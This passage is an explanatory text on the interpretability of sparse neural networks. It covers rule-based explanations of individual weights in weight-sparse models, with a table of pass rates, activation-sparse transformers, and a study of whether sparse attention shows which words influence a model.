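They then restored the weight only where the rule did not apply and calculated the same quantity, which should be close to zero. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.0002 too high, the recovery is 80%. If restoring it only where the rule does not apply leaves the loss 0.0009 too high, the recovery is 10%. The rule passes because the first recovery must be at least 75% and the second at most 25%. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of all positions, since a rule that always applied would give full recovery without explaining anything.

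The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a rule that passed. The strictest test used ten new samples of text and required the average score to be reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from OpenAI) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
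| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest to compare because they share a design and training text. On the strictest test, the share of explainable weights was about six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the percentages by up to 30 points but did not change the order of the four models.

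Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also write that the "great majority" of all weights in the sparse models are explained. This is true only because they count the zeros, which do nothing. In a model with 99% zeros, 99% of the weights would count as explained even if nobody understood any of the others. At least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test, though some may have a role that the rules cannot express. The rules rarely used more than two or three neighbouring tokens, so they could not describe a weight that matters only inside an open quotation.

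A rule that passes also describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes. The researchers' examples show slightly more. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights received separate rules, some for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. These rules show how the neuron's broader response is put together.

### Sparse activity

A network can also be sparse in its activity, with few units active at a time, even if most of its weights are nonzero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active for any token. Another language model then described a sample of neurons and used the descriptions to predict when each would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with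 67% for neurons in a dense model of the same width and 50% for guessing. In 14 of 15 examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce the sparse model's output almost fully, and the median was 12.

Understandable units do not require sparse weights. Ordinary dense models may also be less tangled than researchers have assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the neurons in these models describe circuits as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to separate a model's internal features. According to the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the advantage of zero weights is that they guarantee units interact through few connections.

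### Sparse attention

Older research made attention sparse, rather than weights, in the hope of showing which words a model relies on. A model calculates new attention values for every text, and sparse attention sets most of them to zero, while the trained weights can all remain nonzero. If three words have attention scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.5, the usual formula, softmax, converts them to 53%, 35% and 12%. A sparse alternative, sparsemax, gives 70%, 30% and 0%, so the third word appears to drop out.

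Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether sparse attention shows which words influence a model's answer, using models that classify film reviews and newsgroup posts. These models apply attention to internal representations of the words. Each word has its own representation, but earlier layers have already mixed in information from the other words. A word whose representation gets zero attention can therefore still affect the answer through the representations of other words.

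Meister and colleagues measured each word's influence by how strongly the output responds to small changes in the word, and by how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. Influence remained spread over many words even when attention was sparse. On IMDb film reviews, increasing the sparsity also weakened the agreement between attention and word influence. The researchers found no way to trace sparse attention to a small set of influential words. They call the analysis preliminary and note that measures of influence are an imperfect standard.

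This result shows that a few connections at one point inside a network can lead back to many inputs, though it doesn't count against the circuits in weight-sparse models, which researchers test by deleting nodes. If every unit in such a model receives only four connections, a unit in the fifth layer can still depend on up to 4⁵ = 1,024 inputs.
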